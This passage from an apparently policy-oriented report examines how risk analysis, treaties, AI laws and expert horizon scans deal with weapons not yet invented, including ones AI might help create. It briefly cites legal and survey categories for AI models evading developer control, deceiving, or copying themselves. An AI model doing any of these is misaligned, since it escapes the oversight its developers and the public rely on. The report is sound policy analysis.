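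Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that a one-in-a-thousand failure rate is, if anything, optimistic. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 the American designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, who were experts in a hard science and knew how much was at stake, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

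Safety arguments for colliders have failed too. A key paper behind the safety report for an older American collider, RHIC, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets at no more than 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

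The weakest part of the formula is P(X|¬A), which Ord and colleagues admit nobody knows how to estimate. In their example it is one in a thousand, which makes the total about one in a million instead of one in ten million. When the claimed risk is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, which weakens a possible objection that a mistake could just as well mean the true risk is lower.

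A second, independent argument makes a safety case much stronger. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The main strength of the LHC review is that it did not rely only on black holes evaporating. It also argued from the survival of stars that black holes would be safe even if they did not evaporate.

The correction also applies to AI developers' claims, and safety arguments about AI are much newer than particle physics. If a developer claims a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, but its argument has a 1 in 10 chance of failing and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. A second argument based on the same list of known weapons would add little protection, because a weapon missing from the list would undermine both arguments.

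### Has nature already tried the weapon?

The cosmic-ray argument works because nature has repeated the relevant conditions an enormous number of times, and because a disaster would have been visible from far away. Few weapons meet either requirement. By 1937 the Earth had contained uranium for billions of years without blowing up. This was good evidence that uranium ore would not explode, but it didn't show whether a lump of nearly pure uranium-235, which does not occur in nature, would. Weapon designers create conditions that do not arise naturally, and AI would let them try more of these.

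The survival of stars and planets also does not rule out smaller disasters, because a weapon that killed a million people would leave no trace an astronomer could see. Evidence from cosmic rays puts no limit on what software could do.

In biology, the history of evolution puts a partial limit on unknown dangers. Evolution has produced vast numbers of germs and poisons, and complex life has survived them all. This is some reason to doubt that a close relative of a natural germ would kill everyone, but it does not rule out millions of deaths, which natural plagues have caused. The argument is weaker still for designs that are not known to have ever evolved, such as mirror bacteria.

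The argument would be most useful if an AI system proposed an extreme experiment in physics. Reviewers could ask whether the same conditions occur in nature. If they do, and have not caused harm, reviewers need not worry about mechanisms they have not thought of. If the conditions do not occur in nature, the experiment needs much closer review.

### Counting what has turned up only once

An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest wants to know how much of the forest's life is still missing from the sample. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species:

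chance that the next find is new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the total number of insects caught. The same formula can be applied to reports of dangerous uses of an AI model. Suppose a developer has 200 such reports and sorts them into types, 30 of which appear only once. The chance that the next report is of a new type is about 30/200, or 15 per cent.

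This is because, if one of the 200 reports were set aside at random, there would be a 30 in 200, or 15 per cent, chance that its type appeared in none of the other 199. The next report should be about as likely to be of a new type. The developer can make this estimate without knowing what the missing types are. If another 10 types appear exactly twice (*f*₂ = 10), a related formula used by ecologists, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), gives an estimate of about 45 types still missing.

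*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. The paper treated each route that an input takes through the program as a species. In a week-long test of a program that reads images, the first 12 hours produced 63.6 million inputs, about 5,000 routes and no crashes. Of those routes, 447 had occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 routes had occurred only once, so the estimated chance was about 0.8 in a million.

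A first crash would have counted as a new route, so these figures are also upper limits on the chance that the next input would crash the program. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, a test can therefore set an upper limit on the chance of finding an error next, even if it has found none so far. The same calculation would give an upper limit on the chance of an unlisted danger if its assumptions held for AI.

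Böhme notes that the estimate covers only the inputs the testing tool can generate, and that the tool learns as it runs, which makes its choices less random than the theory assumes. Böhme used the first ten minutes of testing on the image program to forecast that the tests would cover 71.7 per cent of the code by the fifteenth minute. They covered 83.3 per cent, because the tool had reached a new part of the program.

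Something similar would happen every time a developer released a new AI model. The 200 reports are a sample of what people did with the old model, and a more capable one makes possible uses that could not have appeared in them. Attackers, unlike insects in an ecologist's traps, also change the sample by responding to what has already been caught. They learn which requests the developer blocks and try something else, and anyone who succeeds has a good reason to keep quiet.

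The figure also depends on how the reviewers sort the reports. If they used broader headings and only two of those appeared exactly once, the estimate would fall from 15 per cent to 1 per cent, though the danger would be the same. Reviewers can count only what they recognise, so they would probably have filed Schrader's work on tabun under pesticides.

Even an accurate estimate measures how often new types of misuse appear, not how much harm they do, and most would be minor. A tiny chance per request can also be too high for a popular service. At one in a million, a service handling ten million requests a day would see about ten new types every day.

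A high estimate is therefore more useful than a low one. If 15 per cent of a developer's reports are of types seen only once, its list is clearly incomplete, even if attackers later change their methods. A low estimate is modest reassurance about one model, tested in one way, over one period. The formula can't be applied directly to classes of weapon, because each new class would by definition count as seen once.

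### Allowing for what a risk analysis leaves out

Nuclear engineers estimate a reactor's risk by listing the ways it could fail, working out how likely each is, and adding up the results. The total leaves out any failure that is not on the list. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) call this "completeness uncertainty" in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

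Engineers know about some gaps in their analysis of a plant. If the analysis leaves out earthquakes, for example, they can extend it or show that the worst credible outcome is too small to matter. Neither remedy works for gaps that nobody has noticed. For those, Drouin and colleagues turn to other methods, such as safety margins.

NRC staff look at how far a plant's calculated risk is below the relevant guideline. A plant at a tenth of the guideline or less gets a fairly light review, while the operator of a plant close to the guideline has to provide more justification and usually extra precautions. If the listed risks add up to a tenth of the guideline, the unlisted risks would have to be nine times as large for the total to reach it.

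Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used accident records to work out how large such a margin should be. Just before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, they estimate, the real risk to a shuttle crew was about five times what the known dangers implied. For nuclear reactors, three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years make one in 5,000, four times the rate that a major American study predicted in 1975. They suggest these margins for new systems:

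| Conditions | Unlisted risk, as a multiple of known risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, after which the risk has levelled off | 0 | Shuttle and three rocket families |
| Little time pressure, familiar technology, safety first | About 1 | Delta rockets |
| Moderate time pressure, or more pressure and new technology but safety first | About 2 | Atlas rockets, shuttle |
| Significant time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | Shuttle |
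| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond past experience | Up to 9 | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

Some of the evidence is thin. With only three meltdowns, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reactor figure runs from about 0.8 to 12 times the prediction, so the prediction could have been right. But the shuttle and the early rockets also failed more often than predicted, and it would be odd if analysts always foresaw everything that could go wrong.

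Frontier AI, with its new technology and strong commercial pressure, seems to belong near the bottom of the table. If a developer's listed threats added up to a 1 per cent risk, a multiple of 4 would add 4 percentage points for unlisted threats, bringing the total to 5 per cent.

The multiples may not carry over to new classes of weapon, though. Shuttle analysts overlooked some ways to lose a crew, but they always knew that losing a crew was the event to predict. Nobody has shown that the chance of a new class of weapon rises and falls with the risk from known weapons. If a developer halved its known risk with a better filter for biological weapons, the rule would also halve the allowance for unlisted threats, although the filter does nothing about them. Benjamin and colleagues accept that reducing known risks reduces unknown ones only if the protection is general.

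Rocket engineers could also shrink the margin by fixing each fault after it caused a failure, and the total risk typically halved in about 40 flights. Governments could not learn this way about a weapon that kills millions of people, because they would have to wait for repeated attacks.

### Several independent layers

Nuclear regulators also rely on defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. The NRC's history of the idea traces it to military strategy and finds it in American nuclear documents from 1957. It gives the example of a ship with four reasonably reliable engines, which is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one excellent engine, especially if the four engines are of different kinds.

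In 1999 the regulator's advisory committee wrote, in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, that the layers should compensate for all uncertainties, including those a normal risk analysis does not assess. Some layers can do this because they act on the harm rather than its cause. For example, a strong building around a reactor can hold back radioactive material whatever made the fuel melt.

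The benefit of layered protection depends on the layers failing independently. If three independent layers each fail 1 time in 10, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000. But if there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a single event that defeats all three, the chance that they all fail rises to about 1 in 91.

Several of an AI developer's safeguards could easily fail at once against an unlisted weapon. The tests before release, the filter on users' requests and the staff who review suspicious conversations may all rely on the same list of known weapons. If so, all three would miss work on a weapon that isn't on the list, and adding a fourth safeguard based on the same list would not help.

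Other layers do not depend on the list. The NRC's security rules combine prevention with detection and response. For AI, prevention would include protecting against theft and limiting access, while governments and hospitals would handle much of the response. AI has no full equivalent of a reactor's containment building, because a developer cannot take back an idea once a user has read it.

The NRC's history also finds that people have defined defence in depth inconsistently for about sixty years. A developer could therefore claim to have it even if its safeguards share a weakness. An outside reviewer could check the claim by asking whether each safeguard would still work against a weapon that nobody had heard of.

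## How have treaties and laws dealt with weapons not yet invented?

The United Nations' 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covered weapons not yet invented. It lists atomic explosives, radioactive materials, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, then adds any future weapon whose effects would be "comparable in destructive effect" to an atomic bomb or to another weapon on the list (quoted in UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons*, 1990).

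The definition did not ban any weapons. The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments wrote it to establish which weapons to leave to other bodies. According to Time's *Armaments*, an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, proposed that the Commission define the category by scale alone, as anything that could destroy as much life and property as a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. The Commission's own wording sets a less certain standard, because a future weapon has to match only one of the weapons it names, which include both an atomic bomb that can destroy a city and a lethal chemical weapon that may be a single shell.

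Later treaties used the term "weapons of mass destruction" without defining it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. If the 1948 definition applies, this ban already covers any future weapon that meets it, but a state could still build such a weapon and keep it on the ground without violating the ban.

### The Soviet proposal of 1975

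In September 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the General Assembly to support an agreement against "new types of weapons of mass destruction" and new systems of such weapons. His letter and a draft treaty appear in the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975). Gromyko wrote that science could now produce weapons even more dangerous than nuclear ones, but he did not name any. In place of a list of banned weapons, the draft had a note that negotiators would specify them later.

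Even the Soviet draft did not clearly ban weapons that nobody had foreseen. If new kinds of weapon emerged after the treaty took effect, its members would negotiate to extend the ban. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding bullets, had made a similar compromise. Its signatories promised to discuss future inventions whenever someone drew up a "precise proposition".

The draft did not provide for inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating would consult that state and could then complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The complaint had to include evidence. The draft also protected every member's right to do peaceful research, even though the same research might lead to a weapon. Members could withdraw with three months' notice.

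The UN General Assembly (1975) adopted a resolution on the subject that December, with the Soviet draft attached. The next year, a disarmament committee in Geneva discussed the proposal in informal meetings without records, according to its report to the United Nations.

In 1977 the Soviet Union gave four examples of new weapons of mass destruction: radioactive material spread without a nuclear explosion, beams of particles, very low-pitched sound, and electromagnetic radiation, all for use against living things. It also added a general definition that covered future weapons based on scientific principles not yet discovered, provided they were at least as destructive as known weapons of mass destruction.

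The United States, Britain and their allies objected to both parts. They argued that the examples either belonged to existing categories, as radiological weapons did, or were unlikely to cause mass destruction. They thought the general ban was too vague for governments to know what they were giving up, and impossible to verify because inspectors would not know what to look for. They wanted to keep the 1948 definition and negotiate a separate agreement on each new weapon once someone had identified it. Sceptics make much the same objection to testing AI models for unspecified threats.

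The objection about verification is strong, and the Soviet Union's conduct supported it. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975. When Gromyko wrote his letter six months later, his government was secretly expanding an enormous biological weapons programme. But Western states had also joined the convention, although it had no inspectors, so they were apparently willing to accept an unverifiable ban on weapons they could name and had decided to do without.

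Vagueness was probably the greater obstacle. In 1976 the same Geneva committee finished drafting a treaty against using environmental changes as weapons, for example by causing earthquakes or tidal waves. The United States had seeded clouds to make rain during the Vietnam War, but most of the weapons the treaty covers were hypothetical, and still are. Diplomats could ban these weapons because they could describe what such a weapon would do and what it would act on. In 1995 states similarly agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made wide use of them.

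Naming a weapon does not always lead to a treaty against it. The Commission named radiological weapons in 1948, and the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a joint treaty against them in 1979. By 1982, negotiators still disagreed about what the treaty should prohibit, how to define the weapons, and how to check compliance, according to a working group's report to the United Nations. They never finished the treaty. In 2023, a United Nations press release listed a new resolution on prohibiting the use of radiological weapons.

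### What the General Assembly does now

Belarus has sponsored a resolution on new weapons of mass destruction since 1996, and the General Assembly votes on it every three years. It asks the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva committee's successor, to keep the subject under review and, when necessary, recommend negotiations on specific, identified weapons. This follows the Western approach, although the resolution keeps the title of the Soviet proposal.

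The 2017 vote on the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (2017) was 180 to 3. The Assembly's First Committee approved a new version in early November 2026 with 177 votes in favour, according to a statement by Belarus's foreign ministry reported in SB News' *UN adopted Belarus’ resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*. The committee considers drafts before the full Assembly takes a final vote. Even resolutions passed by the full Assembly are generally not legally binding, according to Arab News' *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*.

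If a government identified a new class of weapon, the Conference would be a poor place to deal with it quickly. It decides by consensus, and it has not completed a treaty since it negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of Belarus L.Belskaya at Plenary Meeting*, Belskaya (2026) told the Conference that it remained unable to do its job, but she still favoured a general treaty so that states could ban new weapons of mass destruction before anyone produced them.

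### Banning a purpose instead of a list

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons cover unknown agents through the general-purpose criterion, which bans a substance according to its intended use.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban applies whatever the agent's origin or method of production, even if the agent was previously unknown. A laboratory may keep a small amount of a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine, but may not grow the same germ to fill bombs.

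The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All such chemicals count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. The treaty therefore covered the MegaSyn program's new molecules of 2022 before the program generated them, and anyone who made one as a weapon would violate it.

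An older treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, covered nerve agents before they were invented. It banned the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Germany ratified it in 1929, seven years before Schrader made tabun, so using tabun against another member would have been illegal from the start. But the Protocol did not ban production, and Germany went on to make thousands of tonnes of tabun.

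Purpose can be difficult to prove. A small stock of poison looks the same whether it is for testing gas masks or for an assassination. Quantity helps show the purpose when an army would need tonnes of a substance, but it helps much less when a few grams would be enough.

The criterion also works only within a category. The chemical treaty covers an unknown poison because lawyers can define "toxic chemical" without knowing every example. The biological treaty would cover mirror bacteria, but probably not a nonliving machine that copied itself. The chemical treaty would cover that machine only if it did harm through toxic chemicals.

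In principle, a treaty could ban any device that someone intends to use to kill many people, whatever its mechanism. But that would also cover nuclear weapons and possibly large conventional bombs. The states that own these would want exceptions, so negotiators would soon be arguing again about which weapons to list.

### What the Novichok case shows about lists

The Soviet Union had proposed a treaty against new types of weapon, but its chemists secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, banned Novichoks as weapons but did not include them in its lists of chemicals, called schedules.

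The schedules determine what governments have to report and what inspectors routinely check. A state may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals in Schedule 1, the strictest list, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It has to declare the sites that make them and open them to inspection. Weapons made from unlisted poisons are just as illegal, but inspectors have no routine reason to look for those poisons.

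In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. They survived, but months later a woman came into contact with the poison and died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. In November 2019 the members of the convention agreed to add two sets of Novichok-type agents to Schedule 1, along with a group of other nerve agents that Russia had proposed. These were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty took effect. They came into force in June 2020, 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

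Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled some of the new entries on the schedules but was not listed itself. The schedules were out of date within months of governments updating them for this family of chemicals, but using the agent as a poison was still illegal under the general ban.

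Adding an entry also means publishing enough about a chemical for governments and companies to recognise it. Diplomats had reason to hesitate, because the same information could help someone make the chemical. For Novichoks the added risk was probably modest, since Mirzayanov had published chemical structures in a book in 2008. The choice would be harder for a new class of weapon if the principle behind it were secret.

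The general ban quickly settles whether a new agent is illegal, and the list gives officials something to check. Inspectors may also visit an unlisted site if one member accuses another, but no member asked for such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Members of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, have a separate duty to review their own new weapons. When a member studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon or method's use in some or all circumstances.

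The reviewers ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers could aim it at military targets and limit its effects, and whether it would cause severe, widespread and long-term damage to the environment. They also check it against specific treaties. The general rules don't depend on a known mechanism, so a lawyer could apply them to a device based on newly discovered physics.

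The duty to review a new weapon begins as early as the study stage, but somebody first has to recognise that it is a weapon. A review of tabun could therefore hardly have started before the German army saw it in 1937.

Article 36 also does not require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority of the Protocol's members are known to have a regular review procedure. The United States has not joined the Protocol, though the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. A favourable review may be weak evidence that a weapon is acceptable, because reviewers can apply only existing law. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers was lawful, seven years before states agreed to ban blinding lasers.

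Article 36 puts the duty to review new weapons on states, so a terrorist group or an AI company does not have to review anything. A review could help if a government used AI to develop an unfamiliar kind of weapon, since military lawyers would have to ask how it works and what it does. They would judge whether the government could lawfully use the weapon, but not whether its discovery would make the world more dangerous.

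### How AI laws treat weapons that are not on the list

AI laws apply to developers rather than armies, and most define the dangers by listing them. Their wording matters most for a weapon that clearly falls outside the usual categories, such as nonliving, self-copying machines that someone might design with an AI model and use to kill a thousand people.

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". That means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve a model doing at least one of these things:

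- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A thousand deaths would exceed SB 53's threshold, but a model that only answered a person's questions would have done none of the acts the law covers. A court might interpret "biological weapon" to include a machine that behaves like a germ, but a developer reading the law in advance would have little reason to test for it. The law would apply if the model itself killed people without oversight, whatever weapon it used, but it generally doesn't cover an unlisted weapon used by a person whom the model helped.

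The law requires a state department to review some of its definitions every year, including those that determine which models and developers it covers. The review does not include the list of catastrophic risks, so the legislature would probably have to amend the law to cover a newly identified class of weapon.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same gap. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon or from an AI model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

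SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have gone further. It listed mass-casualty attacks with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by AI models acting with limited human oversight, then added "other grave harms to public safety and security" that were "of comparable severity". The self-copying machines would fit that clause if the model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The wording resembles the 1948 definition, which also gives examples and extends to anything comparably bad. But SB 1047 would have attached legal duties to its list, including a duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

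Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings, so the veto is weak evidence that a clause on comparable harms is unworkable.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to always assess four named risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They also have to list other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which of them are "systemic". Chin lists some of the traits that guide this decision, including harm that spreads quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or is out of proportion to the number of people who cause it. A new class of weapon could have all of these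 traits.

Under the code's wording, a developer could include self-copying machines, but only if the developer thought of them or someone pointed them out. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. A developer could fairly argue that it could not have foreseen a mechanism unknown to science.

| Rule | Status | Would it cover a person who uses AI to invent a weapon outside CBRN and cyberattack? |
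|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Yes, if the developer identifies the risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Generally no |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Generally no |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Yes, if the harm is of comparable severity |

SB 1047's clause would have been easiest to apply after an attack, when the deaths were known and a court could judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Before an attack, it would have given developers a reason to look for unlisted dangers but no method for finding them. Developers could also complain that they couldn't tell how much care was enough, which is close to the Western objection of the 1970s. The complaint is weaker here, because courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care without a law listing every possible accident.

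One practical advantage of the EU's search is that it can cover newly discovered dangers without a new law. Developers that sign the code must consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its panel of independent scientists, including warnings of dangers the companies had missed. But the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act, though they can choose another way to show that they do.

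A company can also promise more than the law requires, as Anthropic does with its research threshold. Stelling and colleagues point out that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. These fines might make a promise to look for unknown weapons enforceable, but they also give a cautious company a reason to keep that promise vague or leave it out.

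## Can experts find new threats before someone builds them?

Most treaties and laws on new weapons have little effect until someone identifies the danger. Governments and scientists have several ways to look for it early. The best established is horizon scanning, a structured search for developments that could matter later, usually by a panel of experts. Novelists and soldiers have also imagined future attackers, and a team at Microsoft searched for a weakness in a biological safeguard. The Los Alamos researchers want to use large numbers of AI agents to search for threats.

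A search for new threats is useful only if it finds dangers that the people responsible did not know about, ranks them sensibly, and leads somebody to act.

### How a horizon scan works

Most scans use some version of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer questions anonymously, see how the others answered, and answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for senior people to dominate and easier for everyone to change their minds. The IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) puts a discussion between two rounds of private scoring and does not require the experts to agree.

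Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, used the IDEA method with 38 participants. They asked for issues that were novel, plausible and likely to have a large effect, and had 83 after merging duplicates. Each participant then scored every issue from 0 to 1,000. Some people score generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted each score to a z-score:

*z* = (score − that person's average score) / that person's standard deviation

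A score of 800 from someone who averages 600, with a standard deviation of 100, becomes 2 because it is two standard deviations above that person's average. A score of 700 from someone who averages 300, with a standard deviation of 200, also becomes 2.

In October 2019, 25 of the participants met at a workshop in Cambridge to discuss the 41 issues with the highest average scores. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue beforehand, and the person who had proposed it could not speak until three others had. After discussing each issue for about ten minutes, the participants scored it again in private, and the organisers kept the top 20.

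*A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), an earlier scan of the same field, had 27 participants, all based in Britain or the United States. One was Eric Drexler, who had proposed molecular assemblers three decades earlier. The group cut 70 issues to 34 and then to 20.

### Do scans find anything new?

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* describes the aim as finding threats and opportunities that are "not well recognized within a particular field". This is a modest standard, because other people may already know about them. On average, 69 per cent of participants in the 2020 bioengineering scan had heard of an issue on the final list before the scan began. Such scans mainly spread knowledge from a few people to others who could use it, and they do little to identify threats that nobody has thought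 of.

Neither bioengineering scan listed a weapon that clearly falls outside the existing categories. Two items on the 2020 list came closest. One was the malicious use of advanced neurochemistry, such as drugs that make a population easier to control, which the panel thought was more than ten years away. The other was the design of proteins for a chosen function, which the panel expected to matter within five years. Kemp and colleagues warned that protein design could produce agents "based on novel mechanisms of action". The panel was right about the technology, which advanced very quickly after 2020, but no such weapon is publicly known.

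The rules of a scan can also exclude the most important issues. Wintle and colleagues left out issues that seemed too improbable, too difficult or too distant, such as xenobiology, the engineering of life with unfamiliar chemistry. They suggested a separate exercise for these issues. Xenobiology includes mirror bacteria, which a group of scientists publicly warned about in 2024.

As a remedy, in 2020 the organisers secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates by proposing more speculative issues. They proposed nine, of which six reached the short list and four reached the final 20. An average pair of participants would have supplied about one of the final 20. This suggests that experts hold back unusual ideas unless someone asks for them, although two people are a very small sample and the organisers may have chosen imaginative ones.

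Conservation has the longest record. According to Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, the annual scans in that field began after conservationists failed to anticipate the environmental costs of the biofuel policies that the United States and the European Union adopted from 2006. *Ten Years On*, a review by the organisers themselves, checked what had become of the 15 topics in the first scan, from 2009:

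| Outcome after ten years | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects, as with microplastic pollution | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 topics, or 73 per cent, had at least moderate effects, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 92 per cent. This is a good record for forecasts made a decade ahead, even allowing for the organisers judging their own work. But it measures only how many of the warnings came true, and for new weapons the dangers the panel missed matter most. Counting those would require listing the decade's important developments and checking which ones the panel left out in 2009, which the review does not do.

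### Do scans rank threats well?

The experts in these panels disagree a great deal. In the first round of the 2017 scan, the typical correlation between two participants' rankings was only 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Averaging the scores partly cancels out individual quirks. Wintle and colleagues compared the scores of 21 people. With a correlation of 0.11 between individuals, a standard formula implies that the average scores of two similar groups of that size would have a correlation of about 0.7. The final ranking is therefore more stable than the individual scores suggest, though it could still be wrong if everyone has the same blind spot.

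Discussion had a large effect on people's scores in 2020. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion worked, but only later events can show whether it improved the scores. Some of the change may also have occurred because 13 participants missed the workshop.

The 2017 list's forecasts have had mixed results. It put human genome editing in the near term, and a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018. But vaccine platforms adaptable to new diseases were listed as more than ten years away, and companies were using them against COVID-19 within three years. Kemp and colleagues identified several such developments, but nobody seems to have checked either list systematically.

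Evidence on the Delphi method more generally is encouraging but thin. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-running Delphi exercise on health, which found 14 of 18 forecasts accurate, and early studies in which the IDEA method did well against prediction markets. Wintle and colleagues call Delphi's record mixed and report the criticism that it gives opinions a false precision. They think extending past trends will probably give a better forecast than Delphi where good data exist, but there are no such data for weapons that nobody has invented.

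### What 272 experts think of the known risks

The largest recent exercise of this type ranked threats but did not search for new ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. In the second and third rounds, the experts could see the group's answers and reasons and revise their own.

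The category closest to new weapons is "dangerous capabilities", in which 120 of the experts claimed expertise. It had the highest average chance of catastrophe:

| Risk | If current practices continue | With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

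The first category covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims, and the second covers people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The categories overlap, so their figures cannot simply be added together. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception, persuasion, hacking and AI systems copying themselves, as well as weapons development, so the 21.5 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that AI will produce a new class of weapon. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count even if nobody died.

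The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, shows how much the average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't measure how accurate such experts are. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Even with precautions, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which suggests that many of them tended to overestimate the risks.

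The list of 24 came from an existing catalogue, which sorted 1,725 risks found in 74 earlier frameworks. An expert who had thought of something new had nowhere to enter it as a separate risk. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on forecasting biological invasions, argues that surveys of priority issues are not horizon scans, because a scan looks for early signs of issues still at the margins of current thinking. The 272 experts' answers are useful evidence of which known dangers worry specialists, but the experts were not asked to look for others.

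### Do scans lead to action?

Conservation again offers the best evidence. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council has used the annual scans in its strategic planning. A similar scan of Antarctic science led to a more detailed plan of the equipment, logistics and cooperation the research would need, which national programmes used to guide their investment. Sutherland and Ockendon put the conservation scan's budget at £9,000 a year, so it could be worth the money even if it influenced few decisions.

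They also find that the most successful issues tend to be specific, such as the spread of invasive lionfish in the Atlantic, because people can respond to them. This is a problem for unspecified threats, since an official can do very little with a warning like "AI may enable new weapons".

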